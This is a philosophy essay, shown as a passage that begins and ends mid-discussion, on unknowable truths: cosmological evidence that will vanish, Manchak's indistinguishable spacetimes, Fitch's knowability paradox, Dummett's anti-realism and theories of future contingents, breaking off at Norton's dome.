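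The first reply is correct that no observation of ours could settle the matter. But this supports suspending judgement about the photon, not concluding that it is gone or that there is no fact about it. An empiricist who suspends judgement can accept that facts are separate from knowledge. To deny that there is a fact, he must also hold that a claim nobody can check is neither true nor false.

### Evidence that disappears

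If our best laws are the reason for believing in unseen facts, it matters that someone's best available laws can be wrong. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (Krauss and Scherrer, 2007) works out what will happen to the three main kinds of evidence that the universe began hot and dense and has expanded ever since.

| Evidence available now | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Distant galaxies are moving away from us | In about 100 billion years every galaxy outside our own small group will have crossed the horizon. The light they sent earlier fades until nobody can see it. |
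| Faint microwave radiation fills the sky | When the universe is about 100 billion years old, the typical wavelength is about a metre and the intensity has fallen by a factor of about a trillion. Before the universe is 50 times its present age, the thin gas between the stars blocks the radiation altogether. |
| Light elements occur in the proportions that a hot beginning would produce | Stars raise the share of helium from about 25 per cent towards 60 per cent and destroy nearly all the deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. |

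Some stars will still be shining by then, so there might still be astronomers. Krauss and Scherrer expect them to believe in a static "island universe", as astronomers did around 1900, even though they could work out from the ages of stars and the amount of helium that their galaxy had not existed for ever. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, would not correct this mistake, because it rules out an unchanging universe only if matter is spread evenly through space, and they would see a single galaxy surrounded by nothing. In *Future Cosmologists Doomed to Err*, Mirsky reports the prediction that they will use the best science available and reach "exactly the wrong answer".

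The prediction depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate, as *Limits and epistemological barriers to the human knowledge of the natural world* (2023) points out. It may also underestimate what future astronomers could learn. *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars* (Loeb, 2011) notes that the galaxy formed by the merger of the Milky Way and Andromeda will keep ejecting stars fast enough to escape it. A few million light years away, the energy of empty space that drives the expansion begins to outweigh the galaxy's gravity, so future observers could measure that energy by tracking the stars. This would not restore the evidence of a hot beginning, but it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that some fact will be unknowable forever.

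Even if Krauss and Scherrer are right on every point, the hot beginning happened. We have evidence of it, and losing that evidence later cannot change the past. Suppose one of the future astronomers argues that the universe did not begin that way because, if it had, somebody in his time could find out, and nobody can. He is reasoning just like the person who denies that there is a fact about an unknowable lamp, and we can see that he is wrong.

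The case also shows that Yudkowsky's rule is a guide to belief, not an account of what a fact is. The astronomers could follow it and still be wrong, because the simplest theory that fits their observations leaves out the expansion. We may be missing some other fact in the same way. Krauss and Scherrer point out that when the universe was a tenth of its present age, nobody could have detected the energy that now drives its expansion.

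### Universes that look the same from inside

Somebody could have known about the hot beginning, and a passenger could see the distant coin. But *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) presents a limit that holds for all observers at all times, even if they pool what they know.

In general relativity, a possible universe is a *spacetime*, a collection of events whose structure determines, among other things, which events light can connect. Nothing travels faster than light, so an observer at an event could have seen only what lies in that event's *past light cone*, the region from which light or something slower could have arrived. The philosopher David Malament called one spacetime observationally indistinguishable from another if every event in the first has a past light cone with the same structure as that of some event in the second. Only spacetimes that permit a kind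 of time travel can contain what Manchak calls a God point, an event from which an observer could see everything. In 2009 Manchak proved Malament's conjecture that every spacetime without a God point is observationally indistinguishable from some different spacetime.

The proof shows how to build the second spacetime, B, from the first, A.

1. Choose a series of events *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on in A, such that every past light cone in A fits inside the past light cone of one of them. Since A has no God point, each of these light cones misses some part of A.
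2. Take infinitely many copies of A.
3. Join the first copy to the second with a wormhole, a passage between two regions of spacetime. To make it, cut a slit in both copies, in a region that the light cone of *p*₁ misses, and attach the edges of one slit to the opposite edges of the other.
4. Go on linking the copies into a chain. Choose the places for the slits so that the first copy preserves everything visible from *p*₁, the third everything visible from *p*₂, the fifth everything visible from *p*₃, and so on. The even-numbered copies serve as buffers.

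Suppose Alice lives in A. Everything she could have seen also appears, unchanged, somewhere in the chain. The same is true of everyone else in A, so all their observations together fit B as well as A. The reverse need not be true, because an observer in B who had seen a wormhole would know that she did not live in A.

B is obviously contrived, as Manchak concedes, but he needs it only to refute the claim that all possible observations would determine the shape of the universe. We cannot exclude B by requiring that the same physical laws hold everywhere, because cutting and joining spacetime does not change its local properties. We would have to assume something about the universe as a whole, such as that the part we see is typical of the rest. Manchak doubts that we are entitled to assume this, because we see such a tiny part. He borrows the cosmologist George Ellis's comparison to an ant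 on a Sahara dune that concludes that the world is made of sand.

The theorem removes one defence of the knowability principle, though it is not evidence that there are unknowable facts, since like Wolpert's it starts from models that are already definite. With the coin, a defender could say that somebody was able to look. Here, no observer in A could tell A from B. If the difference had to be observable by someone in A, there would be no fact in A about whether its space continued through wormholes into endless further copies, each with its own stars. It is hard to see how the existence of all those stars could be unsettled in a world that does not contain them.

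The defender's best reply is that Alice can know without observation that she doesn't live in B. A description of B has to specify where infinitely many slits go, so by Yudkowsky's measure B is much more complex than A. Russell's hypothesis that the world came into being five minutes ago, complete with false memories, fails for a similar reason, and few people think it prevents us from knowing anything about last week. If simplicity can justify knowledge, Manchak's title overstates the result. The dispute is then about what counts as knowledge, and neither side needs to deny that A and B are different universes.

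### More facts than statements

Rescher (2006) argues in *How Much Can Be Known?* that there are too many facts for us to know them all. He assumes that knowing a fact of this sort requires being able to state it. Any statement is a finite string of letters and other signs, so one could in principle put all possible statements into a single endless list, ordered from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length.

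He argues that facts do not fit into such a list. Suppose that the lamp is on a dimmer and that its brightness at every instant between noon and one o'clock is a fact. Each instant corresponds to a number between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor showed that no list contains all of these numbers. Given any list, write down a number whose first decimal differs from that of the first number, whose second decimal differs from that of the second number, and so on, using no 0s or 9s. The result differs from every number on the list. There are therefore more instants, and more facts about the lamp's brightness, than statements to express them. Rescher (2019), in *Quantitative Epistemology*, distinguishes three sizes. What people actually know is finite, what they could state is at most as numerous as the whole numbers, and the facts outnumber both.

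The argument assumes that time and brightness really vary continuously, with infinitely precise values, which is open to doubt. It also assumes that facts are distinct from statements. Someone who thinks a fact is just a true statement will deny that there are more facts than statements. Rescher also mentions the philosopher Patrick Grim's worry that the idea of "all the facts" may be as incoherent as that of the set of all sets. That would be a problem for Wittgenstein's totality of facts, but Rescher's argument about the lamp needs only the facts about its brightness during one hour.

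If we grant the assumptions, he proves that no single language can express every fact about the lamp. He does not identify a fact that nobody could know. Another language might name an instant that ours leaves out, and people can also pick out instants without naming them. Somebody watching the lamp can think "it is this bright now" at any instant she likes, though not at all of them.

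## The claim that every truth can be known

Rescher assumes the lamp has some brightness at every instant, including instants that nobody will ever pick out. Some philosophers doubt that we know what we mean by this. They defend the knowability principle outright, mainly with arguments about language.

### Meaning and evidence

The logical positivists, who worked mainly in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, held that the conditions that would verify a statement give it its meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) summarises their view. A sentence that nobody could verify would then be meaningless, and so not true. It follows that every truth could be verified by somebody.

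On this view, if nobody could ever verify either "the lamp is on" or "the lamp is off", both sentences are meaningless. But we have to understand a sentence before we can work out that nobody could verify it. For example, we know that nobody can test Yudkowsky's claim about a cake at the centre of the Sun because we understand the claim.

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett gave a more careful argument from the 1950s onwards. Isaacson and Rumfitt's *Michael Anthony Eardley Dummett* (2018) describes it roughly as follows.

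1. On the usual view, to understand a statement is to know what would make it true.
2. Speakers can rarely put this knowledge into words, so crediting them with it is empty unless it shows fully in what they do.
3. The only behaviour that could show it is a readiness to agree to the statement on recognising that it is true.
4. If a statement could be true when nobody could recognise it, that readiness would not show that a speaker knew what would make it true in such a case.
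5. So understanding a statement is knowing when there are grounds for asserting it, and truth cannot outrun the evidence that somebody could have.

Suppose Ann learned to say "the lamp is on" by seeing lit lamps and touching warm bulbs. According to Dummett, nothing she does could show that she understands what it would be for a lamp to be on where nobody could ever detect it.

A realist, who thinks a statement can be true even if no one could have evidence for it, can answer Dummett with a principle Dummett accepted. Unlike the Vienna Circle, Dummett held that the parts of a complex statement determine its content. A speaker shows that she understands "hot", "gas" and "at the centre of" when she talks about kettles and cities. If the parts determine the whole, she also understands "there is hot gas at the centre of the Sun", whether or not anyone could go there. To resist this argument,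 Dummett has to add that the content the parts determine is itself a matter of evidence, which is the point in dispute.

Isaacson and Rumfitt report that many critics see step 2 as a philosopher's prejudice about how language ought to work. One of Dummett's own examples also raises a problem for his account of "or", in which he wanted grounds for "A or B" to consist of grounds for A or grounds for B. He imagined that Captain Hardy heard the dying Nelson say either "Kismet, Hardy" or "Kiss me, Hardy" and could not tell which. Hardy had excellent grounds for the whole statement, but perhaps no listener could have had grounds for either half. The case shows that people can have good evidence that one of two things happened without having evidence that favours either, but it does not refute the knowability principle, since Nelson presumably knew what he had said.

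Dummett's best-known example is the question of whether Jones, who died without ever having been in danger, was brave. *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”* explains a case of this kind through behaviourism, on which statements about character are really statements about behaviour. In danger, a brave person reacts bravely and anyone else reacts like a coward. Jones did neither, so on this view it was neither true nor false that he was brave. Dummett answered the objection that Jones *would* have reacted one way or the other by saying that only the sort of fact we have learned to treat as grounds for a statement can make it true, and not something "of which we can have no direct knowledge".

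The verdict on Jones is plausible, but it depends mostly on what bravery is. If bravery consists only of conduct in danger, no fact settles whether Jones was brave, because he never faced danger. If it is a lasting condition of the brain that causes such conduct, Jones may well have had it despite his quiet life. Similarly, a lamp is on if current is flowing through its filament, whether or not anyone tests it.

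According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett thought that whether every truth can be known was a separate dispute for each subject, so someone could reject unknowable truths in arithmetic but accept them about the past.

### Questions with no answer either way

The knowability principle is written *p* → ◇K*p*, or "if *p*, then possibly K*p*". Here K*p* means "somebody, at some time, knows that *p*", and "possibly" covers what could have happened as well as what does happen. Let *p* be "the lamp is on at noon", and suppose that nobody could ever know whether *p* is true.

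1. Nobody could know that *p*.
2. Nobody could know that not-*p*.
3. If *p*, somebody could know that *p*. By line 1 nobody could, so not-*p*.
4. If not-*p*, somebody could know that not-*p*. By line 2 nobody could, so not-not-*p*.
5. So not-*p* and not-not-*p*, which is a contradiction.

The knowability principle leads to a contradiction, so it cannot justify the step from "nobody can know" to "there is no fact either way".

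Changing to intuitionistic logic, the logic of the constructivists who follow the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, does not help. When intuitionists assert not-*p*, they claim a proof that nobody could prove *p*. They do not assume that either *p* or not-*p* holds, and they do not infer *p* from not-not-*p*. Lines 1 to 5 use neither principle, so intuitionists must accept them.

Intuitionists can avoid this problem by denying that there are questions for which neither answer can be known. *Dummett and Revisionism* (Wright 1981) explains how this denial can be consistent with modesty about what we can find out. An intuitionist may admit that we cannot guarantee a means of verifying or falsifying some mathematical statement, but has reason to distrust the inference that possibly no such means exists. Intuitionists can therefore keep the knowability principle, but they can no longer use it to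 argue that there is no fact about the lamp. That argument starts from the premise that nobody can know either way, which they can never grant. A proof of that premise would refute their principle without showing that there is no fact about the lamp.

The defender's other option is to call the lamp's state indeterminate. Lines 3 and 4 then show only that "the lamp is on" is not true and that "the lamp is off" is not true, and the defender does not infer "not-*p*" from "it is not true that *p*". This breaks the ordinary match between a statement's being true and things being as it describes, so the defender must explain what the lamp is like. Some cases have such an explanation. The word "on" may be too vague for a faintly glowing filament, and neither "Jones reacted bravely in danger" nor "Jones reacted like a coward in danger" is true, because Jones met no danger. Perhaps an open future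 would supply another explanation. But the fact that nobody can find out whether the lamp is on does not explain anything about the state of its filament.

### Fitch's proof

The most famous objection to the knowability principle requires only a truth that nobody happens to learn, not a question that nobody could answer. The logician Alonzo Church set it out in 1945 as the anonymous referee of a paper by Frederic Fitch, and Fitch published the objection in 1963. Scholars identified Church as the referee only in 2005.

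Bjerring (2011) gives the example of a fly that loses its right wing at a certain spot in Australia's Great Sandy Desert on 4 April 1444. Let *p* be the statement that this happened, and suppose *p* is true and nobody ever knows it.

1. *p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*. (Assumption)
2. If line 1 is true, somebody could know that line 1 is true. (The knowability principle, applied to line 1)
3. So somebody could know that *p* and that nobody ever knows that *p*. (From 1 and 2)
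4. Suppose that somebody does know this.
5. Then she knows that *p*, and she also knows that nobody ever knows that *p*. (Whoever knows "A and B" knows A and knows B)
6. Then somebody knows that *p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*. (What people know is true)
7. Line 6 is a contradiction, so nobody knows what line 4 supposes.
8. Lines 4 to 7 rely on logic and not on anything about flies, so nobody *could* know it.
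9. Line 8 contradicts line 3, so, given the principle, the assumption in line 1 is false.
10. The same reasoning applies to any other statement, so there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
11. So for every truth, somebody at some time knows it.

The conclusion that every truth is known is absurd, since nobody has counted the molecules in everyone's left thumbnail. As it stands, the principle that every truth can be known is therefore false if even one truth is unknown.

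Lines 4 to 8 show, without using the principle, that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know. A passer-by could have seen the fly lose its wing, but nobody could know both that it lost the wing and that nobody ever knows it did. Each of these is an ordinary fact, and if each obtains, so do the two together. Their conjunction is then a counterexample to the claim that whatever obtains, somebody can know.

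Church himself doubted the rule behind line 5. A person might know a conjunction without drawing out its parts, he wrote, because "it is an empirical fact that there are fools." The philosopher Timothy Williamson added that distraction or sudden death could also stop someone from drawing them out, and he found a version of the proof that does not use the rule. This version starts with a truth that is not part of any conjunction that somebody knows. Nobody could know "this is true, and it is not part of any conjunction that somebody knows", because knowing it would make that truth part of a known conjunction.

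In *Unknowable Truths*, Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) think that Church's doubt is serious and that Williamson's repair rests on a disputable assumption, and they offer an argument that avoids both problems. Let α be the true statement that everything that is actually true is true. α would have been false if anything had been different. For each number *x*, consider this statement: "Either α, or nobody ever knows anything and the Sun's mass is exactly *x* kilograms."

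The first half is true, so the whole statement is true, and by the knowability principle somebody could know it. If somebody did know it, the second half would be false, because somebody would know something. The first half, α, would then have to be true, and everything would be as it actually is. Somebody could therefore know the statement only if somebody actually does. The principle implies that for *every* number *x*, somebody at some time knows the corresponding statement, although nobody will ever think of most of those numbers.

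They also give a simpler argument. Suppose that no mind ever rises above a certain level of sophistication. Then some true and very detailed description of the physical world implies that no mind rises above that level, and is too complicated for any mind below it to know. Any mind able to know the description would have to be above that level, which would make the description false.

### Changing the logic

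An intuitionist can accept Fitch's proof down to line 10 and reject line 11. From "there is no truth that nobody ever knows" she can infer that if *p*, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows that *p*. She would have to cancel a double negation to conclude that somebody knows that *p*. She can even consistently add that not all truths are known. Williamson suggested in 1982 that Fitch's proof is therefore a reason for supporters of the knowability principle to adopt intuitionistic logic, not a refutation of their view.

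This reply faces a serious problem outside mathematics. The intuitionist must still accept that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then not-*p*. So if nobody ever knows that the fly lost its wing, it did not lose it, and if nobody ever knows that it kept its wing, it did not keep it. Philip Percival pointed out in 1990 that if nobody ever knows either way, these conclusions contradict each other. This contradiction requires only a question that nobody ever *does* answer, whereas the earlier one required a question that nobody *could* answer, and there must be a great many questions that are never answered.

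The intuitionist can again soften her wording by denying both that there are undecided questions and that every question gets decided. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that nobody has explained why we should prefer this to the common-sense claim it replaces.

Dummett welcomed the intuitionistic consequences of the principle. In 2009 he proposed that "not-A" means that we could never, even in principle, be entitled to assert A. Goodsell and colleagues test this proposal on the sentence "No rock is such that nobody ever thinks of it." The sentence is false, because there are rocks deep underground and on distant planets that nobody will ever think of. On Dummett's reading, however, it is plausible, since we could not single out a rock as one that nobody ever thinks of without thinking of it. His reading replaces a claim about rocks with a claim about what we can assert.

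### Restricting the principle

Other defenders keep classical logic, or leave the choice of logic aside, and apply the principle to fewer statements. Neil Tennant applies it only to statements that can be assumed to be known without a provable contradiction, which excludes line 1 of Fitch's proof. In 2001, Dummett applied it only to "basic" statements and defined the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts.

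Critics complain that such restrictions serve only to escape the proof. Tennant replies that Fitch found truths that are unknowable for purely logical reasons, whereas realists and their opponents disagree about whether a statement's *subject matter* could make it unknowable. He is right that the question about subject matter is more interesting, and it is the one that matters for the lamp. His restricted principle still covers "the lamp is on", so Fitch's proof alone does not defeat the argument against facts about unknowable lamps.

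Williamson tried to show that Tennant's version fails too. Let *p* be "there is a fragment of Roman pottery at that spot", and suppose that *p* is true but nobody ever knows it. Let *n* be the number of books now on Williamson's desk. Consider the statement "*p*, and if anybody ever knows that *p*, then *n* is even." It is true, because *p* is true and nobody ever knows it. If the restricted principle covers this statement, somebody could know it. Anyone who knew it would know that *p*, so *n* would be even. But *n* stands for one particular number, and a number that would be even in one possible situation is even in all of them, so *n* is in fact even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that *n* is also odd.

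Tennant answers that one of the two statements breaks his rule. If *n* is 13, knowing the first statement would imply that 13 is even, which is itself a contradiction. The reply works if "13 is not even" is a truth of logic, and he and his critic were still arguing about it in 2010.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno recover Fitch's conclusion while applying the principle only to *p* and K*p*, which Tennant's restriction allows. They assume that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. They also assume the converse of the principle, that anything somebody could know is true. Dummett stated his principle in both directions. But if "could" has its ordinary sense, the converse is false. Even if a lamp is off, somebody could have known that it was on if it had been on.

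In *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, Fan (2026) keeps the principle that every truth can be known, but restricts "every truth" to statements that a finite mind could grasp as candidates for knowledge. A mind that can grasp a statement can also grasp its denial and the claim that somebody knows it, but it need not be able to grasp every conjunction. Fan uses a small model to show that the principle can then hold even though people do not know every truth.

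| Situation | *p* | *q* | What people there know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual one | True | True | Neither *p* nor *q* |
| First alternative | True | False | *p*, and that *q* is false |
| Second alternative | False | True | *q*, and that *p* is false |

In this model, the principle covers only *p*, *q* and their denials. In the actual situation, *p* and *q* are true and nobody knows either, but people would know *p* in the first alternative and *q* in the second. The statement "*p*, and nobody knows that *p*" is true only in the actual situation, where nobody knows it, and the principle does not cover it.

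The model is consistent, but nobody in it could know Fitch's strange conjunction or even the plain statement "*p* and *q*", which is also true only in the actual situation. Greg Restall's more modest principle may be better. He accepts that some truths are unknowable but holds that each truth is equivalent to a conjunction whose parts somebody could know.

Fan also mentions a past event that left no recoverable trace. We can grasp the statement that it happened, but no finite agent could gather enough evidence to know it. The example is meant to show that we can grasp a statement without being able to know it. But if the event did happen, the statement is a graspable truth that nobody could know, so even the limited principle is false. A defender of the principle would have to insist that somebody could have been there to see the event.

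An earlier paper, *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (Fan 2023), counts a truth as knowable if a person would know it after some truthful public announcement. Under this definition, every logical truth is knowable, and for each truth a person does not know, there is a corresponding truth she cannot know. For example, Ann cannot know the statement "It is raining but Ann does not know it", although Bob may know it. Fan also proves that nobody can know that a particular statement is a truth she cannot know, since she would then know that it is true. The definition automatically makes the simple fact about the fly's wing knowable, because somebody could announce it. It therefore suits puzzles about the logic of knowledge better than questions about what physics allows anyone to find out.

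### Knowing about this world from another

Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that the principle should concern what is *actually* the case. If *p* is actually true, then in some possible situation somebody knows that *p* is true in the actual one. We can know facts about situations we are not in. For example, I can know that I would be in pain if a dentist pulled my tooth, although no dentist is pulling it. Similarly, somebody in a merely possible situation could know that, in ours, the fly lost its wing and nobody ever found out. This is not a contradiction, because "nobody" refers to people in our situation and the knower is not one of them.

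Williamson objects that this person would need some way to single out our situation. If she says "actually", she refers to her own, and she has no causal link to ours. Edgington later answered that she may share our history up to some point, and so could think of our situation as the way things would have gone if, say, she had not stopped to look at the fly. It is less clear that this identifies our situation in all its detail.

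Williamson's other complaint is that "actually *p*", if true, is true in every possible situation. The new principle therefore covers only necessary truths, whereas people who believe that truth depends on evidence want to include contingent ones. Goodsell and colleagues add that, on one standard definition of "actually", the proposition that *p* is actually true is a tautology whenever *p* is true. Edgington's principle then requires only that somebody could know a tautology, which nobody doubted.

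### Knowing afterwards

In this debate, K*p* means that somebody knows that *p* *at some time*. The positivists and Dummett had no reason to require more, since evidence found later still counts. Isaacson and Rumfitt add that Dummett required only that a suitably placed thinker could have had the justification, even if nobody did. On that version, the passenger who can look at the coin beyond our horizon is enough to make the truth about it knowable.

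Most results about unpredictability, such as those about the contrary switch and the chaotic lamp, therefore do not conflict with the principle that every truth can be known, because anybody can observe the outcome when it happens. Whether such a result can be used to argue against a fact about the lamp depends on when the principle requires somebody to know that fact.

| Version of the principle | What a proof about the lamp must show before the version applies | Is it enough to prove that nobody can forecast the lamp? |
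|---|---|---|
| If *p*, somebody could know it at some time | That nobody could ever know the answer, before, during or after | No |
| If *p*, somebody could know it afterwards | That nobody could learn the answer later | No |
| If *p*, somebody could know it in advance | That nobody could know the answer beforehand | Yes |

A few of the limits are permanent, such as the toy agents' inability to learn an object's original position and momentum together. The first version of the claim applies to these, and anyone who accepts it faces the contradiction described above.

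The in-advance version is the one that would imply that what cannot be predicted is not a fact, and Fitch's reasoning refutes it. Fan notes that the proof works for any operator that implies truth and passes from a conjunction to its parts. "Somebody knows before noon that" is such an operator. Suppose the lamp will be on at noon and nobody knows this before noon. By the in-advance version, somebody could know before noon that the lamp will be on *and* that nobody knows this before noon. But anyone who knew this would make the second half false, so nobody could know it. The in-advance version therefore implies that somebody always knows beforehand what will be true at noon, so a single truth about noon that nobody knew beforehand refutes it.

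A defender of the claim that every truth can be known can restrict it, as Tennant did, to simple statements such as *p*, "the lamp will be on at noon". If nobody can forecast the lamp's state, the restricted claim implies both not-*p* and not-not-*p*, unless the defender says that the lamp's state at noon is indeterminate until noon. On that view, there is no fact at breakfast about whether the lamp will be on, even if everyone in the room will see it burning a few hours later. This requires a theory of time, which does not follow from a theorem about forecasters.

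## An unsettled future and an unpredictable one

Philosophers defended theories of this kind long before anyone proved a theorem about forecasters. In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle considers a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. *How is the asymmetry between the open future and the fixed past* (Grandjean 2019) reconstructs the argument in five steps, roughly as follows.

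1. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is either true or false.
2. If it is true, it is true now, and if it is false, it is false now.
3. If it is already true or already false, the present settles whether there will be a battle.
4. So the present settles whether there will be a battle.
5. The same goes for every other event, so the present settles the whole future.

Aristotle could not accept line 5. On the usual reading, he rejected line 1, and with it bivalence, for future contingents (statements about matters that nothing yet settles). None of the lines is about what anybody can know.

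Line 3 is the weak point. Suppose Ann guesses on Monday that the lamp will be on at noon on Tuesday, and it is. If her guess was right, the lamp had to come on, but it doesn't follow that anything on Monday made it come on. Grandjean reports a reply of this kind by Fabrice Correia and Sven Rosenkranz, who hold that a statement about tomorrow can be true today because of how things will be tomorrow. On this view, the truth of the guess depends on the lamp, not the reverse.

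A stronger argument replaces line 3 with a claim about what exists.

1. A truth needs something in the world that makes it true.
2. Only the past and the present exist, so tomorrow's events are not yet part of the world.
3. The past and the present, together with the laws, leave both states of the lamp possible.
4. So nothing in the world makes "the lamp will be on" true, and nothing makes "the lamp will be off" true.

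Premise 1 is Armstrong's, premise 2 is a theory of time, and premise 3 is a claim about physics that is false if determinism is true. Grandjean also prefers to explain the future's openness by what exists, with facts about what did happen and none about what will happen. This argument is the best case for saying that the lamp's being on tomorrow does not obtain now, and it does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

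### Four ways to treat "the lamp will be on"

Anyone who accepts that argument still has to account for ordinary statements about the future. Suppose it is breakfast time, nothing yet settles whether the lamp will be on at noon, and "off" means "not on".

| Treatment | "It will be on" | "It will be on or it will be off" |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | A third value | The third value |
| Thomason | Neither true nor false | True |
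| Todd | False | False |
| Barnes and Cameron | True or false, but unsettled which | True |

In the 1920s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave future contingents a value of ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true. The value of "not *p*" is 1 minus the value of *p*, and "*p* or *q*" takes the higher of its parts' values. So "it will be on or it will be off" also gets ½, although Aristotle insisted that one or the other must happen. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that the same problem affects any rule that sets a compound's value by the values of its parts alone. Since "on" and "off" both have the value ½, "on or off" must get the same value as "on or on", which really is unsettled.

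Richmond Thomason avoided this in 1970 by modeling time as a tree. Each path up through the branches is a history, a complete way things could go. A statement is true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The lamp is on in some histories and off in the rest, but it is on or off in every history, so "on or off" is true.

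One drawback is that truth and obtaining are no longer equivalent, since we cannot say that "the lamp will be on" is true if and only if the lamp will be on. Some familiar reasoning also fails. If a statement is true only when every history agrees, "the lamp will be on" implies that the lamp's state is already settled, and so does "the lamp will be off". Normally we could then conclude from "on or off" that its state is already settled. In Thomason's system we cannot, which is an advantage, because that inference resembles the argument about the sea battle. His tree also shows that one can coherently deny that "it will be on" is true without asserting that it will be off. The defender of the knowability principle needed that distinction, but here it comes from the branching of the world rather than from a limit on knowers.

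Patrick Todd keeps bivalence and argues that all future contingents are false. He takes "the lamp will be on" to mean, roughly, that the lamp is on in the one future that is going to happen. If there is no such future yet, the statement is false, just as Russell thought "the present King of France is bald" was false because France has no king. "The lamp will be off" is false for the same reason. So "it is not the case that the lamp will be on" is true, but it does not follow that the lamp will be off.

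Thomason's and Todd's views both conflict with how people ordinarily talk. On either view, "I will brush my teeth tonight" is not true if anything could still prevent it. And when the lamp comes on, we want to say that Ann's guess was right all along. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green reply that someone who makes a prediction risks their credibility on the outcome, so it can make sense to assert something whose truth is unsettled. This explains why people make predictions, but not why a correct one seems to have been true when it was made.

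Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron keep both bivalence and "on or off". They hold that it is settled that "the lamp will be on" is either true or false, but not settled which. Ann's guess on Monday is therefore true or false, and on Tuesday we can say that it was true. It is hard to explain how this differs from the statement's having a truth value that nobody knows. Their answer has to be that even a complete description of reality would leave it unsettled which value the statement has. Some people find such indeterminacy unintelligible when it is in the world and not in our words.

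### Obtaining now and obtaining at noon

The sentence "The lamp's being on at noon tomorrow does not obtain" is ambiguous. In a tenseless sense, a state of affairs obtains at its own time, and someone can refer to it from any other time, much as someone in London can talk about the rain in Oslo. In a tensed sense, a state of affairs obtains *now* only if it is already settled that things are, were or will be that way. People who believe the future is open deny that the lamp's being on tomorrow obtains now, but they can agree that at noon the lamp will be in one state or the other.

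So an open future would show that there is *not yet* a fact about the lamp, not that there is never one. Anyone who believes in the block universe, in which all times are equally real, thinks we need only the tenseless sense. Ellis describes and rejects this view in *Physics in the Real Universe*. Someone who rejects it will say that at breakfast there is nothing at noon tomorrow to refer to, whereas there is already rain in Oslo.

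Relativity makes the tensed claim hard to state for the whole world. Suppose two people meet in the street, one standing still and the other walking towards the Andromeda galaxy at 5 kilometres an hour. Because Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, the walker's "now" there is about four days later than the other person's. A battle there that is two days in the future for the standing person has therefore already happened for the walker. If events are settled as they become present, we need to know whose present counts, and special relativity provides no basis for choosing.

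Ellis replies that the universe grows along each object's own path through spacetime, as measured by a clock carried on that path, rather than slice by slice. This removes the need for a universe-wide present. But the same problem returns if we ask how far Andromeda's path has grown by the time the lamp's path reaches breakfast.

The philosopher Howard Stein developed another reply, that events are settled only relative to a place and time. The events settled here and now are those in our past light cone, and observers who meet here agree on which events those are, however they are moving. The battle in Andromeda is then unsettled for both people in the street. But whether the Sun has kept shining for the past eight minutes is also unsettled, which is not what most people mean by an open future. The reply would also be circular if we chose the past light cone because it is exactly the region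 we could have news of, since that would assume the knowability principle. A better reason to choose it is that only those events could have influenced us.

Some defenders instead appeal to cosmology. Our expanding universe has natural slices on which matter is spread roughly evenly, and these could serve as a worldwide present. But the slices depend on how matter is arranged, and the laws do not require them. *Is Time Travel Too Strange to Be Possible?* (Mulder and Dieks 2017) mentions a rotating universe that Kurt Gödel found among the solutions of Einstein's equations, in which some paths loop back into their own past. No worldwide present fits that universe. Defenders can also posit a true present, but it would be undetectable, like absolute rest.

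These replies keep the tensed claim defensible, but they have drawbacks. The tenseless claim, that the lamp is in some state at its own place and time, does not require a worldwide present.

### Which way the support runs

If the lamp's state at noon is unsettled, nobody can know it at breakfast. For Łukasiewicz, Thomason and Todd, this follows directly, because knowledge requires truth and neither "it will be on" nor "it will be off" is true. Barnes and Cameron need a further step, because they hold that one of the two is true. Presumably nothing at breakfast could show anybody which one, so believing the true one would at best be a lucky guess.

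An unpredictable future need not be unsettled. The lamp that multiplies its number by ten has a settled state at noon tomorrow if the starting number has a twenty-fifth decimal, even though nobody can measure that decimal. The physicist Nicolas Gisin denies that such numbers have all their decimals, but on grounds other than the difficulty of measuring them. We should expect unpredictability if the future is open, but also if the outcome depends on details too small to measure, so unpredictability by itself barely favours one explanation over the other.

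Ellis moves rather quickly between an unsettled future and an unpredictable one. In one of his examples, a wine glass falls to the floor, and nobody watching can say how it will shatter because they do not see the tiny defects in the glass. He grants that the process is deterministic in classical physics and that enough data about the defects might make it predictable. Yet shortly before this example, he contrasts the present with "the undetermined future".

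Ellis's next example counts against the inference. A block slides along a table and friction stops it. Once the heat has dissipated, nobody can tell whether the block came from the left or the right. If a state were unsettled whenever nobody could work it out, the block's past would be as open as the glass's future, but Ellis holds that the past is "fixed forever". His case for an open future must therefore rest on something else, namely quantum chance, which he takes to be part of the physics itself and not a lack of information.

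Łukasiewicz was more consistent, accepting that a past event whose effects have all disappeared is no longer a fact but only a possibility. By that reasoning, the servant who burned the letter about Caesar's breakfast might have made it unsettled what Caesar ate. Most people who believe in an open future don't want an open past, and premise 2 of the argument above avoids one by including the past in what exists.

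### Norton's dome

Premise 3 requires a real failure of determinism, and the philosopher John Norton found an apparent one in Newton's physics. A tiny ball rests exactly at the top of a rigid, frictionless dome. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by (2α/3g)*r*^(3/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and α sets how steep the dome is. Newton's second law then gives the ball an outward acceleration of α√*r*.

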